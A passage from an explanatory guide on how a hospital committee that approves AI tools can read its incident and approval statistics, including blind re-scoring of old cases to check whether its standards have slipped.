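| Many results just inside the limit | Somebody is adjusting the results | Vendors stop improving once they pass |

Unusually few findings can also be a warning. *Broken Promises* (2021), from the advocacy group NursingHome411, recommends looking for patterns of low citations by state and region.

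A few incidents are weak evidence that one reviewer is less careful than another. Suppose two reviewers have each approved 20 similar tools, and one of them approved the tools involved in four of the five incidents so far. If both reviewers were equally careful, a split at least this uneven would still occur 38% of the time. The committee should recheck some of that reviewer's approvals before it blames anyone.

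The approval rate is especially hard to interpret. Suppose the committee approved 20 of the 40 tools it reviewed in its first year and 30 of 40 two years later. The rise may mean that vendors prepare better or that the committee has lowered its standards. To find out, the committee can ask its current reviewers to score the 40 first-year cases again, after someone has removed the names, dates and original verdicts and mixed the files with new ones.

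If the current reviewers approve about 20 of the old tools, the standard has held and the applicants have improved. Suppose instead that they approve 28, accepting 9 tools that the committee originally refused and refusing 1 that it approved. The approval rate on the same cases has then risen from 50% to 70%, so a lower standard accounts for about 20 of the 25 percentage points. If the standard hadn't moved, ordinary disagreement between reviewers should produce about as many changes in one direction as the other. A split at least as uneven as 9 to 1 would happen by chance only about 2% of the time.

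*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) applies the same idea to software that decides what AI agents may do. Before adopting new rules, operators can run them on a frozen set of old cases to see which decisions would change. The software gives the same answer every time, so any change comes from the rules. The hospital has to allow for human inconsistency, and for reviewers who recognise an old tool and remember how it turned out.

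The committee should then go through the nine tools it would now approve. If six pass because the committee raised the limit after testing its own nurses, and it published that change, it has learned something. If nobody can explain the other three, the committee should return to its old standard for similar cases and recheck the tools it has approved in the meantime.
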